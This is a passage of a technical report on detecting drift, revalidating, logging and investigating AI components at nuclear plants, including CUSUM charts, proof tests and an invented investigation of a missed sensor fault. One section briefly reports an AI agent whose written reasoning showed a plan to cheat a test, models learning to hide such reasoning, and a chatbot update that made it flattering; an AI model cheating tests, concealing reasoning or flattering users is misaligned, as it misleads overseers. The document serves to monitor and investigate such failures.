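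The usual statistical test for this distance assumes independent readings, but readings from successive minutes are very similar. With 43,200 independent readings, one for each minute of a 30-day month, a distance of only 0.007 would count as significant, whereas with 30, one for each day, the limit would be about 0.25. The plant should therefore set the limit from the distances between healthy months in its own records, and compare July with earlier Julys.

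SafeML, a method for monitoring classifiers, uses distances of this kind to estimate how much accuracy a model may have lost and to call for human intervention when the data shift. Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Q-SafeML*, describe it as one of the few techniques of its type that a standards document cites, but say that setting its threshold remains difficult. The original method uses only the data, so it works with any classifier but can miss model drift. For example, the new pump changes the relationship between speed and flow but may leave both distributions almost unchanged. The method can also raise an alarm over warm water that the detector handles well.

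#### Prediction residuals

A residual is the difference between a reading and the model's prediction of it. Residuals can reveal the new pump, because the predicted flow is now consistently too low, but they cannot show whether the model or the sensor is wrong. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) adds that prediction errors may grow only after the process has changed, so methods based on them can detect drift late, especially when it is gradual.

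A language model that advises staff has no residual, meaning no difference between predicted and measured values, to monitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) warns that a decline in performance may be harder to assess in language applications than in those that analyse instrument data. It gives the example of a model that sorts staff reports by priority and severity, which may start to misclassify them as staff leave and new people write in a different style, even though the equipment has not changed.

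#### Confirmed errors and overrides

Confirmed misses are the most direct evidence of drift, but they accumulate slowly. Suppose drift raises the detector's miss rate from 5 to 30 per cent. With four real faults a year, the first miss would take ten months on average, and the plant might not discover it until the next calibration. False alarms are noticed sooner because an engineer investigates each one, but their number can stay constant or fall as a detector becomes less sensitive.

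An override occurs when staff reject the AI's output. A rising override rate may mean that the model is getting worse or that staff trust it less, while a falling rate may mean that the model has improved or that staff have stopped checking. Engineers can distinguish between these explanations by re-examining a sample of both accepted and rejected alarms, including the reasons staff gave at the time. Overrides give no information about faults that the detector missed.

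#### Known faults inserted as proof tests

Operators test protection systems on a schedule because a failed system can look the same as a working one until it is needed. Similarly, a fault detector that raises no alarms may be working or may have failed. In a proof test, engineers insert known faults into a copy of the live data and check that the detector finds them.

The interval between tests determines how long a failure can stay hidden. If a component fails at an average rate *λ* and engineers test it at intervals of *T*, the share of time it spends in a failed state is approximately

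*U* ≈ *λT* ÷ 2

provided that *λT* is small, the test always reveals the failure and the plant repairs it at once. Suppose that drift makes the detector useless once every four years on average. With a yearly test, it would be useless for about 12 per cent of the time, which already exceeds the permitted miss rate of one in ten. With a monthly test, the figure is about 1 per cent.

Inserting one fault is enough to reveal a detector that has stopped working, but detecting a partial decline requires many. Engineers could insert 200 faults each month, using the same mix each time, and investigate if the detector misses 19 or more. A detector with a 5 per cent miss rate would reach that limit by chance only about once in 14 years. If the miss rate rose to 10 per cent, the test would catch the decline in somewhat more than half of the months, and at 15 per cent it would do so almost every month.

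These tests cover only the faults that engineers insert, and because they run on a copy of the data, they don't check the sensors or the alarm screen. Some applications allow a more complete test. In one use case that ONR examined, an AI component would estimate how runny radioactive sludge is from video of falling drops, to advise operators how far to fill a storage container. The developers will probably train it on materials with known properties, dropped in a test rig. If operators could safely drop one of those materials in front of the plant's camera every month, they would test the camera, the lighting and the model together.

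#### The gap in US guidance on periodic testing

The US NRC's regulatory guides describe acceptable ways to meet its rules. The Southwest Research Institute examined more than 500 of them for the agency and found potential gaps concerning AI in 71. It sorted the gaps into eight categories, the largest of which covers periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. The guides in this category imply that people carry out the tests. The gap therefore mainly concerns AI that takes over a technician's task, and closing it would not necessarily settle how often to test the AI itself.

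NRC (2026) contrasts traditional in-service testing, which is prescriptive and periodic, with condition monitoring, which assesses equipment continuously and may use machine learning. If continuous monitoring replaces a scheduled pump test, drift in the model weakens the only remaining check on the pump. The plant would then need to proof-test the model instead of the pump.

The NRC considers its framework generally sufficient for AI but says some areas may need clarification. That is consistent with gaps in fewer than one guide in seven, but it gives engineers little help in choosing a test interval. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that an NRC working group preferred new guidance over revising the existing guides one by one or writing new rules. This guidance could include technical reports, a general AI guide and desk guides for staff. He also notes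 that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an assessment is complete.

### A CUSUM chart for slow drift

Engineers can detect a small, lasting change sooner by adding up evidence from day to day. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from industrial quality control that does this. For the feedwater detector, engineers calculate the average size of the residuals across all 200 sensors each day. They subtract the average for a healthy reference period and divide by the standard deviation of the daily figures in that period. The result, *z*, is normally near zero and rises when the model fits the plant less well. The running sum is

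*S*(today) = max(0, *S*(yesterday) + *z* − 0.25)

and the chart signals when *S* passes 8. The 0.25 is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. It is half the size of the shift that the engineers want to detect, which is half a standard deviation. The chart is one-sided because only a rise in the residuals suggests that the model fits less well.

If *z* is 0.1, 0.9, 0.6, −0.3 and 1.2 on the first five days, the sum is 0, 0.65, 1.00, 0.45 and 1.40. None of those days would attract attention on its own, but after a lasting shift of half a standard deviation the sum rises by about 0.25 a day.

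The statistician David Siegmund found an approximation for the average time until a signal:

days ≈ (*e*^(−2*Δb*) + 2*Δb* − 1) ÷ 2*Δ*²

Here *Δ* is the shift minus the allowance, and *b* is the threshold plus 1.166. With no shift, *Δ* is −0.25 and *b* is 9.166, which gives a false signal about every 740 days. With a shift of half a standard deviation, *Δ* is +0.25 and the chart signals after about 29 days. A simpler rule that signals when a single day's value exceeds three standard deviations also gives a false signal about every 740 days, but takes about 160 days to detect the same shift.

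| Threshold | Days between false signals | Days to find a shift of 0.5 | Days to find a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77 | 13 | 6 |
| 6 | 250 | 21 | 9 |
| 8 | 740 | 29 | 11 |
| 10 | 2,070 | 37 | 14 |

Raising the threshold by two makes false signals about a third as frequent and delays detection of the smaller shift by only eight days. A high threshold is therefore worthwhile if the plant can tolerate the delay. The feedwater plant can, because the chart checks the detector's health and does not replace its four-hour alarms.

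The formula assumes that daily figures are independent and follow a normal distribution. Figures from neighbouring days are often similar, so false signals will be more frequent than the table shows, and engineers should try the chart on several years of past data before they set the threshold. The formula also assumes that the shift happens all at once, so fouling that takes six months to produce a shift of half a standard deviation will take longer to detect.

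Giving each sensor its own chart would stop the average from hiding a problem in a single sensor, but 200 charts with a threshold of 8 would produce a false signal about every four days. To get back to one false signal in 740 days overall, the engineers would have to raise the threshold to about 18.5, and each chart would then take about 71 days to detect the smaller shift. Grouping sensors by pump or steam generator is a reasonable compromise.

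### Deciding whether to retrain

A drift signal is a reason to investigate, and retraining is only one possible result. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) points out that sensitive triggers lead to excessive retraining, while cautious ones let performance keep declining. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) treats each moment as a choice between waiting and updating, weighing the resources an update needs and the delay before its results are known. In a safety-critical plant, most of those resources go into proving that the new version is good enough.

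*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026), which concerns models that estimate unmeasured quantities in process plants, describes two policies: retraining on a fixed schedule, such as every week, or retraining when a measure stays above its limit for several periods in a row. The study also suggests a trigger based on a decline relative to a recent baseline, but this can miss gradual drift. If errors grow by 1 per cent a month and engineers always compare with the previous month, a 5 per cent trigger will never activate, although errors will be nearly 13 per cent larger after a year. The results from the last full validation are a safer baseline.

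### From a drift signal to a new version

#### Diagnose

Suppose the feedwater chart signals on 20 June. The engineers find that most of the increase comes from six sensors around one feedwater pump, which technicians replaced on 18 May, according to the maintenance records. The water balance on the steam generators agrees with the flow meters, so the meters are probably right and the model is out of date. If the balance had disagreed, the engineers would have sent a technician to check the meters and would not have changed the model.

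Plant staff knew about the pump change 33 days before the chart signalled. The chart is meant to detect unplanned changes. A planned change should trigger a check of every AI component that uses data from the affected equipment, through the same work-order system that notifies operators of the change.

#### Restrict

While the model is out of date, the detector should give no result for the six sensors, and technicians should compare their readings with other channels by hand. The detector can continue to check the other 194 if it still detects test faults inserted there. Engineers also have to decide whether they must report the episode.

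#### Retrain

Technicians first calibrate the sensors that will supply the new data, so that the model does not learn a faulty reading as normal. Engineers can then train a new model from scratch or adjust the existing one with new data, a distinction made in *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (2025). Adjustment needs less data, but data from a month of summer operation at full power do not show how the plant behaves in winter or at low power. A model adjusted only on that month may lose what it had learned about other conditions, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) names this as a weakness of models that learn continuously from industrial data. Mixing old and new data reduces the risk, as long as the engineers leave out old data that no longer match the plant's behaviour with the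 new pump.

*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) shows how updating a model with data from a narrow range of conditions can soon make another update necessary. The researchers built a model of a 3D-printing process that updated itself when its predictions got worse. It once signalled drift although they had not disturbed the process. Each update used data from a limited range of nozzle heights, and the nozzle was rising steadily, so the model was soon working outside that range again. The update improved the predictions, but the drift detector could not distinguish data drift from model drift. The IAEA advises that a badly degraded model may need complete replacement, because repeated corrections can fit it too closely to recent data.

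#### Revalidate

Revalidation means repeating some or all of the tests after a change. ONR and its partners examined revalidation in their regulatory sandbox, a project in which regulators and companies worked through possible uses of AI between September 2025 and March 2026. Their mock safety cases had to support three claims: that people had defined the system's requirements well enough, that the system met them at the start, and that it would keep meeting them. Monitoring and revalidation support the third claim.

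The project found that both intentional changes, such as upgrades and maintenance, and unintentional ones, such as a shift in the data, can invalidate earlier evidence. It also found that not every change calls for complete revalidation. ONR recommends a proportionate impact assessment that asks whether a change affects the inputs, the quality of the data, the model's behaviour or safety functions that depend on it. The report is not a formal regulatory position and does not specify which tests to repeat, so a plant has to work that out. For the feedwater detector, the result might be:

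| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A technician recalibrates one flow meter | Inserted faults on that meter and its neighbours |
| Cooling water becomes warmer than in the training data | Scenarios at the new temperatures, with and without faults |
| Technicians replace a pump | Every scenario that involves the pump, then all tests of the retrained model |
| Engineers retrain the model for any reason | The whole scenario catalogue, the statistical tests and a period of shadow operation |
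| Designers change only the alarm screen | Exercises with the engineers who use it |
| The plant decides to calibrate sensors less often | The hazard analysis and the required miss rate, although the software is the same |

A retrained model can be better on average and still be worse in important conditions. Suppose the old version missed 20 of 200 inserted faults and the new one misses 12. If the old version caught seven of those 12, the engineers should look at what the seven have in common before they accept the new version. If all seven occur at low power, the new version has a weakness there, even though it misses fewer faults in total.

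Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a model will pass a test by chance. A model that misses one fault in ten has about a 5 per cent chance of catching all of 29 test faults. If engineers train ten such models and their results are independent, there is about a 38 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Engineers should therefore use one set of faults to choose between versions and keep another for the final test. Collecting enough faults for both sets is difficult at a plant with four new faults a year, which is a good reason not to retrain every month.

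#### Release, with a way back

The new version of the model runs alongside the old one before replacing it, and engineers examine the cases where they disagree. They also reset the runtime monitors, because limits calculated for the old model's scores may not suit the new model's. The plant keeps a complete copy of the old version, including its alarm thresholds, monitor settings and the software that prepares its data, and staff practise restoring it.

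Reverting to the old detector helps if the new version has a defect, but not if the plant has changed, because the old detector still gives wrong results for the new pump. If the new version fails too, the fallback for those six sensors is regular calibration.

#### Correcting the output instead of the model

*Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) proposes a way to avoid urgent retraining in process plants, where new samples, laboratory analysis and retraining may take hours or days. Its system, ROAM, leaves the validated model unchanged. It reads shift logs, maintenance records and some process signals, and adds a limited correction to the model's output. If the records are unclear or the signals conflict, ROAM reduces the correction or returns to the original output.

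Limiting the correction makes the possible harm easier to assess. If the correction can never exceed 2 per cent, engineers can test the plant with an error of 2 per cent in either direction. But staff would now act on the corrected output, and the validation covered only the original. The plant should treat the correction as a new AI component, especially since ROAM uses a language model and depends on what people write in the logs.

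### Models that a supplier updates

A supplier may change a model for reasons unrelated to the plant, such as another customer's complaint. ONR expects supply contracts to support secure and traceable updates where a change could invalidate earlier evidence. It also warns that suppliers may cite intellectual property when a plant asks for proof that the product meets its requirements. The operator remains legally accountable even if it delegates some oversight, so it needs staff who can judge the supplier's evidence.

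The contract should give the plant a version number for every change, notice before it takes effect, the supplier's test results, and the right to stay on the old version until the plant has finished its own tests. This is harder when the system is a language model that runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier could replace the model, its instructions or the documents it searches, and any of these changes could alter the answers while the screen looks the same. The plant can keep a private set of questions with known answers, ask the system these questions at regular intervals and after every announced change, and compare the answers one by one.

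Moving a model to another plant or task is also a change, even if the software is identical. ONR says the new application needs its own assessment and revalidation, although general lessons from the first application can speed up that work. Those lessons are less useful if people at the new site rely on the AI more heavily.

### Models that keep learning in service

Some developers want models that update themselves during operation. *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (2025) keeps training the model after deployment and says this should improve accuracy and robustness over time. Continuous learning could prevent a decline like the one seen on the testbed between 2017 and 2019, but a model that learns from all operating data will also learn from data recorded during faults.

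Suppose a feedwater flow meter drifts by 0.1 per cent a week and the detector retrains itself every week on the last four weeks of data. The detector's baseline lags the meter by about two or three weeks, so the reading never differs from the baseline by more than about 0.3 per cent. After 20 weeks the error has reached 2 per cent, the size the plant defines as a fault, and the detector has raised no alarm. The CUSUM chart would probably miss the drift too, because every update makes the residuals small again.

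The IAEA warns that self-training models can reinforce their own errors and says the process should involve people, such as a quality assurance group or the department responsible for the task. The sandbox project avoided the problem by considering only models that stay fixed after training. Its findings therefore offer little support for a model that changes every night, since nobody could complete even a modest revalidation before the next version arrived.

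A plant can keep much of the benefit of continued learning by letting a copy of the model learn while the approved version stays fixed. Engineers can compare the two every few months. If the copy is better at finding inserted faults and technicians have confirmed that the sensors were sound, it becomes a candidate for release and goes through the same tests as any other new version.

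## Recording and investigating AI events at the plant

A plant can learn from a missed fault or a drift signal only if people report it and find out why it happened. Nuclear plants already have a process for this, usually called the corrective action programme. The same process can cover AI components, but they need clearer rules on what to report and much better records.

### How a plant handles its own events

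The safety guide SSG-50, from the IAEA, defines an event as anything the operator did not intend whose actual or potential consequences for safety are not negligible. It recommends roughly these steps:

1. **Report.** Anyone at the plant can report a problem, anonymously if they prefer, and contractors can use the system where it is relevant to them.
2. **Screen.** A team that understands both the equipment and human behaviour judges the significance of each report against written criteria and decides how deeply to investigate.
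3. **Investigate.** Serious events get a formal root-cause analysis, by people with enough independence from the managers involved. For lesser ones it is enough to find and correct the apparent cause.
4. **Correct.** The manager who must carry out an action helps to develop it. If it will take a long time, the plant considers temporary measures.
5. **Check.** The plant reviews whether the action worked. If a similar event happens again, investigators also ask why the earlier action failed.

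This process starts with a condition report. According to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, condition reports cover anything from broken office chairs to leaks. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* assumes about 40 reports a day, or 14,600 a year.

Most event reports describe low-level events, which had little effect, or near misses, in which something stopped the problem in time. The IAEA encourages staff to report both because the reports can help prevent worse events. Suppose a runtime monitor catches four in five of an AI component's wrong outputs, and staff catch nine in ten of the rest. Only one wrong output in 50 gets through, so a plant that records only the ones that get through loses 98 per cent of its evidence. Near misses are a biased sample, though, because the 49 errors that the monitor or staff caught were probably easier to catch than the one they missed.

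Reports also have to reach the people who need them. The UK nuclear industry's National Operating Experience and Learning Group (2015) wrote that many, if not all, investigations find that earlier experience could have prevented the event.

### What should count as an AI event

The IAEA's definition is broad enough to cover AI, but a technician at the end of a shift needs a more concrete one. An AI event can be defined as an occurrence in which an AI component's behaviour, or people's use of it, departed from what the plant intended in a way that could have affected safety. The following criteria are a proposal and are not part of any standard.

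| Criterion | Example | How the plant would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed miss | Calibration shows that a flow meter reads 3 per cent low, and the detector raised no alarm | Calibration record |
| Rejected output that people nearly acted on | A technician is about to disconnect a healthy sensor when a colleague sees that the monitor had rejected the alarm | Somebody reports it |
| Use outside the operating envelope | Operators consult the detector during an accident | Somebody reports it |
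| Slow fallback | The detector stops, and technicians start comparing readings by hand two days later | Work-order times |
| Drift signal | The CUSUM chart passes its limit | Automatically |
| Unapproved model change | A supplier alters a language model's instructions overnight | Version number or regular test questions |
| Lost records | A full disk stops the log for a week | Automatically |

The last criterion follows an argument in a blog post, *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*. When staff who account for nuclear material find a break in their records, they pause or halt operations until the records are reconciled, and the post criticises the lack of such a rule for AI systems. Stopping the feedwater detector for every gap in its log would be excessive, because the plant is safe without it. It would be reasonable to switch from an AI controller to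 its fallback when the controller's log has a gap.

Use outside the envelope is probably the hardest to find. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, write that people in the industry increasingly use generative AI to analyse data and write reports, and that this use is poorly documented. They want staff to declare AI use in every part of nuclear work. A box on the work-order form would be a start, but staff will leave it empty if they expect punishment. The IAEA recommends a "just culture", under which people are not punished for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but gross negligence and wilful violations are not tolerated. An engineer who asks a public chatbot about a pump during a night shift could fall into either category, so the plant should tell staff beforehand whether it would punish this.

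#### Where to set the threshold

The threshold for filing a condition report has to be low enough to capture near misses but high enough that the screening team can handle the volume. The number of reports depends on the type of AI. The feedwater detector may raise 12 false alarms a year, and its three monitors may together wrongly reject its output 36 times. If staff reported all 48 occurrences, ten such components would add 480 reports a year, or about 3 per cent of the usual total. But if staff ask a language assistant 500 questions a day and 2 per cent of its answers contain an error, reporting each of those answers would add ten reports a day, raising the usual total by a quarter.

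A plant could therefore record events at two levels. Software would log every false alarm, rejection and override, and engineers would review the totals each month. Staff would write a condition report only when one of the criteria in the table applied or a monthly total exceeded its limit. In doubtful cases, the screening team could ask what would have happened if the next layer of protection had also failed. For example, a wrong answer about an emergency cooling pump would require a report even if the engineer noticed it immediately, while a similar error about an office printer would only be logged.

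### Keeping enough records to replay an event

To replay an event, engineers give the same model the same inputs and check that it behaves as it did before. They can then change one thing at a time to find the cause. For this they need:

| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Version of the model, its thresholds and the software that prepares its data | Engineers may test a newer version that no longer has the fault |
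| Version of the training data | They cannot tell whether the model had seen a similar case |
| Inputs exactly as the model received them | The plant's archive may hold different values |
| Outputs, including scores that raised no alarm | They cannot confirm that the replay matches the event |
| Monitor readings | They cannot tell whether a monitor failed or somebody ignored it |
| What the operator saw and did, with times | They may blame the model for a misread screen, or the reverse |
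| Plant state, including equipment out of service | They cannot judge the consequences or rebuild the event in a simulator |

Engineers are most likely to get the inputs wrong, because they assume that the plant archive already has them, when many archives use compression that removes small fluctuations the detector received. Storage space is not a good reason to rely on the archive, because the detector's 200 sensors produce 288,000 readings a day, which at eight bytes each is less than one gigabyte a year. The IAEA advises starting an investigation as soon as practicable so that information is not lost. For software, that may mean copying the logs before anyone restarts the system.

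#### Language models

A language model needs a longer record. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) includes in the log the instructions, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the configuration of the tools around the model. It also includes each call to a tool, such as a search, with its results and any error messages. For an assistant that searches past events, the record also needs to include the passages it retrieved, because the model may have accurately summarised the wrong document. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NIVA users can chat with their search results, so earlier turns of the conversation belong in the record too.

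*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public AI incident databases usually lack the details needed to investigate an incident, because reporting is voluntary and the details can be sensitive. There is also no standard way to analyse AI system logs, according to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). A plant should therefore specify in the supply contract which records it will get.

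Even with a complete record, an identical rerun may give a different answer. A language model usually picks each word at random, with likelier words picked more often. Turning off this randomness helps but may not be enough. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two words have almost equal scores, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and each later word depends on the words before it.

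A single harmless rerun is weak evidence that an assistant is safe. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer 2 per cent of the time, there is a 36 per cent chance that 50 reruns will all be harmless. Engineers would need 149 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the dangerous answer again. They should keep the original output and report how often the reruns reproduce it.

### A missed drift, from report to correction

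In this invented event, a technician takes feedwater flow meter B out of service for calibration on 3 November, and a missing part keeps it out for 15 days. Meter A, on the same pipe, starts to drift low on 5 November by 0.2 per cent of its range a day. On 15 November its error reaches 2 per cent, which the plant counts as a fault. The detector should identify A as faulty within four hours, but it raises no alarm until 18 November, six minutes after the technician reconnects B. Calibration confirms that A is reading low by 2.6 per cent of its range.

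The maintenance engineer reports a confirmed miss. The screening team works out that the error is 15.6 kilograms a second on a meter with a range of 600, or about 3 per cent of the flow to one of four steam generators. The calculated reactor power was therefore about 0.8 per cent too low, and the reactor may have run slightly above its licensed limit. The steam generator's water balance did not detect the error because it raises an alarm only at about 17 kilograms a second. The team orders a root-cause analysis and separately considers whether the plant must tell the regulator.

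Engineers replay the recorded inputs through the stored version of the detector. In the four hours after the error reached 2 per cent, the highest score for A is 0.58, as in the original log and below the alarm threshold of 0.70. They then notice that B's readings match A's to the last decimal place. When a meter is out of service, the plant computer uses the neighbouring meter's reading instead and marks it as a substitute. Since a software update in September, the gateway that passes data to the detector has been dropping the mark. The detector therefore received A's reading twice and treated the copy as independent confirmation.

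To test this explanation, the engineers change only the input for B:

| Input for meter B | Highest score for meter A | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of A, as recorded | 0.58 | No |
| No reading | 0.81 | Yes |
| Estimate of the true flow | 0.93 | Yes |

#### Why "the model was wrong" is not a root cause

Reporting that the model misjudged meter A would be accurate but would only restate the event, much as "operator error" does after an accident. It could also lead investigators to retrain the network, which might teach it to handle this case while the gateway continued to drop the mark.

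Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups: system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as inputs and tools; and cognitive errors, in which the AI misunderstands something or decides badly. Cognitive errors lead most directly to the event, but they arise from the other two. Here the cognitive error was the low score, the contextual factor was the unmarked copy, and the system factor was the absence of unmarked copies from the training data.

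The engineers then ask why nobody prevented this. The scenario catalogue included drifts with a neighbouring meter out for calibration, but the simulator left the missing reading blank, and the detector passed. The envelope monitor counted the copy as fresh data. The September update triggered no tests because the plant treated it as office software rather than a change to the detector's inputs. This last cause is the most useful to fix because it could produce quite different failures elsewhere.

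Neither the substitution nor the update would have caused the miss by itself. Ezell and colleagues describe a similar problem at OpenAI, where an update in April 2025 made a chatbot excessively flattering. The company thought this might have been the combined effect of several changes that each seemed beneficial.

The IAEA also asks investigators to look beyond the original fault. They check where else the same condition exists and find that the plant computer can substitute readings for 34 of the 200 sensors. They check where else the same cause could do harm and find other programs that receive data through the gateway. They also look for common-cause failures. The power calculation averages A and B, so the copy removed the protection that averaging should have provided. If B had been working, the error in calculated power would have been half as large.

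#### Corrective actions

| Action | How the plant checks that it worked |
|---|---|
| Until the repair, the detector gives no verdict on a meter whose neighbour is out of service, and technicians compare its readings by hand | A supervisor reviews the comparisons every week |
| The gateway passes on the mark, and the detector treats marked values as missing | Technicians disconnect one meter of each type and look at what the detector receives |
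| The envelope monitor rejects two readings that stay identical for ten minutes | Engineers run the new rule on a year of past data and count false rejections |
| Every change to the data path of an AI component triggers an impact assessment | An auditor examines the next five changes |
| A new scenario joins the catalogue | The detector passes it, and engineers include it in the monthly inserted faults |

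The new scenario starts with the plant steady at full power. Meter B goes out of service, the plant computer substitutes meter A's reading without marking it as a substitute, and A drifts low by 0.2 per cent a day. To pass, the detector must identify A as faulty within four hours of the error reaching 2 per cent, or the screen must show that the detector cannot assess A. Variants use the last good value of B as the substitute, a lower reactor power, or no drift, to check for false alarms. The scenario leaves out the mark so that the detector does not depend on the gateway repair alone.

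### How far explanation methods help

Explanation methods are meant to show why a model gave a particular output. One common type, feature attribution, estimates how much each input contributed. In the worked event, it might have shown that meter B's reading lowered the score for A the most. That would have directed the engineers to the right input, but they would still have had to discover that the reading was a copy and trace it to the gateway.

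Attribution is also unreliable when inputs move together, as readings from neighbouring sensors do. Suppose one model predicts that the flow at A equals the reading at B, and another predicts that it equals the average of B and C. Whenever B and C agree, the two models give the same answer, but attribution assigns that answer entirely to B in the first model and only half to B in the second. If B fails, the first model's prediction is much worse. An engineer who sees only one model's explanation would have an incomplete idea of which sensors could have supported the same answer.

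Changing an input and rerunning the model gives stronger evidence, because it tests directly whether the output depends on that input. The altered input must still be physically possible, or the engineers will learn only how the model responds to conditions that cannot occur.

Language models can write out their reasoning, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends studying it because it often shows signs of unsafe behaviour before the model acts. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat in a test, but they add that models could learn to hide the behaviour when developers penalised such reasoning in training. Investigators should treat the written reasoning as a lead and check it against the tool calls and plant data.

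CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect the black-box problem to make the causes of AI failures hard to determine. They suggest building systems from separate modules so that the faulty part is easier to find. The worked event supports that advice. The engineers found the cause without understanding how the network worked internally, because the fault happened to lie outside it. If every input had been correct and familiar, the replay would have reproduced the miss without explaining it. The plant would then have to record the cause as unknown, narrow the operating envelope and rely on the fallback.

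### When AI sorts the condition reports

Nuclearn assumes that each condition report takes 15 minutes to read, so reading 40 a day takes ten hours. Reuters Events puts the cost of the process at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and notes that manual judgements are subjective and sometimes wrong. Utilities were already due to demonstrate AI for this work at an American Nuclear Society (2020) session. The software typically learns from old reports and how staff classified them, then categorises new ones and sends them to the right department.

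*Why We Invested in Nuclearn*, by the investor SJF Ventures, reports a case in which two Nuclearn products together automated 87 per cent of more than 38,000 condition reports, saved over 5,600 hours of engineering time and were 99.95 per cent accurate in decisions that matter to regulators. The time saved is plausible, since it works out at about ten minutes for each of the roughly 33,000 automated reports. SJF Ventures does not explain how the accuracy was measured.

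Other figures are more modest or less specific. Nuclearn assumes that software screens about half of the reports, which would save about 1,800 hours a year based on its other figures. Jensen Hughes, a second supplier, claims in *Data Advisr™ AI-Driven Maintenance + CR Processing for Nuclear Facilities* to cut review time by up to 80 per cent. ScottMadden has tracked more than 60 AI deployments at US nuclear plants and found no quantified benefit for roughly 60 per cent of them. Screening is also only part of the work. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) divided the plant work process into phases and found that planning alone accounted for over 42 per cent of the cost.

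#### Reports about AI that AI screens

A sorting program could misfile the reports that describe AI events. The technician in the worked event might write "Meter A reads low, recalibrated", and the program would correctly send this to the instrument workshop, where nobody would ask why the detector had missed it. Past reports contain few AI events, so the program has had few examples to learn from.

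Nuclearn's sorting software could misfile every report about AI and still have high overall accuracy. If 15 of 38,000 reports concerned AI and the software misfiled only those, it would be 99.96 per cent accurate. Nuclearn also sells an AI assistant, so the software could be sorting reports about the company's own product, and a common cause could make both fail.

A plant can reduce this risk with a rule, written in conventional software, that sends a person any report that mentions an AI component or equipment that supplies its data. People should also read a random sample of the rest. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one automated decision in a thousand is wrong, they would have to check 2,995 and find no errors. At ten minutes each, that would take about 500 hours, or 9 per cent of the time saved in the Nuclearn case. SSG-50 goes further and recommends that a multidisciplinary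 team screen the reports and that designated people with suitable skills assign the codes.

#### The objection that the paperwork is safety work

In *Fission for Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, 2025), Khlaaf and Guerra argue that writing safety documents helps the people responsible for a risk to understand and control it. If software writes the documents, those people don't gain that understanding. Khlaaf and Guerra add that reviewers tend to trust convincing text, so a careful review could take longer than writing the document without AI. They support this with a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent, although those tools date from early 2025.

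Most of their argument is about licensing documents, which engineers write, whereas a sorting program only classifies reports that staff have already written. But they also consider delegating the work of learning from incidents incompatible with safety culture. In the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra attributes the safety of nuclear energy partly to the time people spend understanding what went wrong.

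Jerrold Vincent, a co-founder of the supplier Nuclearn, takes nearly the opposite view. He told Appleyard in *Working smarter in nuclear* that the "bloat" at nuclear plants is in documentation, compliance and procedure writing, not in safety or operations. He accepts that these tasks are necessary but considers them a poor use of highly trained people.

Both sides have a point, and which one matters more depends on the report. An engineer learns almost nothing from classifying a report of a broken chair, and ten hours a day of such work leaves less time for investigations. But someone who reads every report may notice that three unrelated departments have mentioned odd readings since the September update. A program can search for such patterns across more reports than anyone could remember, but it may not recognise a new one. To test what it would lose by automating, a plant can have the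 screening team continue to read everything for several months while the program sorts a copy. The plant then counts the problems that the team noticed only in reports the program would have handled alone.

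## Sharing AI operating experience between plants

In the invented event of the missed drift, the plant repaired a gateway that had been feeding copied readings to its detector. Other plants may run the same gateway or detector, and that repair does not fix their equipment. They need to hear about the event, work out whether it applies to them and test their own equipment.

### When many plants run one model

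Suppose 20 plants run the same version of the feedwater detector and each has four real sensor faults a year, for a total of 80. Together they accumulate the 29 faults needed to test the one-in-ten limit in a little over four months, while a single plant needs about seven years. For a limit of one in a thousand, pooling cuts the time from about 750 years to 37, which is still too long to be useful.

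The pooled count is valid only if every plant reports its misses and runs the same version. If the supplier releases a new version every three months, each version is exposed to only 20 faults. Even if it catches all of them, the plants can only claim a miss rate below about 14 per cent.

Sharing matters even more when something goes wrong. If a flaw in the model causes a miss at any given plant once in ten years on average, the first miss among the 20 plants will come after about six months. If the other plants hear about it and correct the flaw within 60 days, probably none of them will have the same miss in the meantime (the expected number is 0.3). If the news takes five years to reach them, seven or eight of the other 19 will have had it. Twenty plants with different detectors of equal quality might have as many misses in total, but a miss at one would reveal little about the others.

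Comparing reports from several plants can also reveal a common cause behind misses that each plant alone would put down to bad luck. Suppose two plants each report a miss that occurred while a neighbouring meter was out for calibration. If a neighbouring meter is out one-fiftieth of the time, this would happen by coincidence 1 time in 2,500. Analysts who compare 50 equally rare features would find at least one such match by chance about 2 per cent of the time, so two reports justify only a closer look. A third report with the same feature lowers the chance of a coincidence to about 1 in 2,500, even after allowing for all 50 features. Analysts can make this comparison only if the reports state which equipment was out of service.

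### The existing channels

| Channel | Who reports | What it takes in | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS) | Countries with nuclear plants | Events, near misses and lessons useful to others | Users whom each country designates |
| World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) | Nuclear operators worldwide | Events and performance data | Mainly members |
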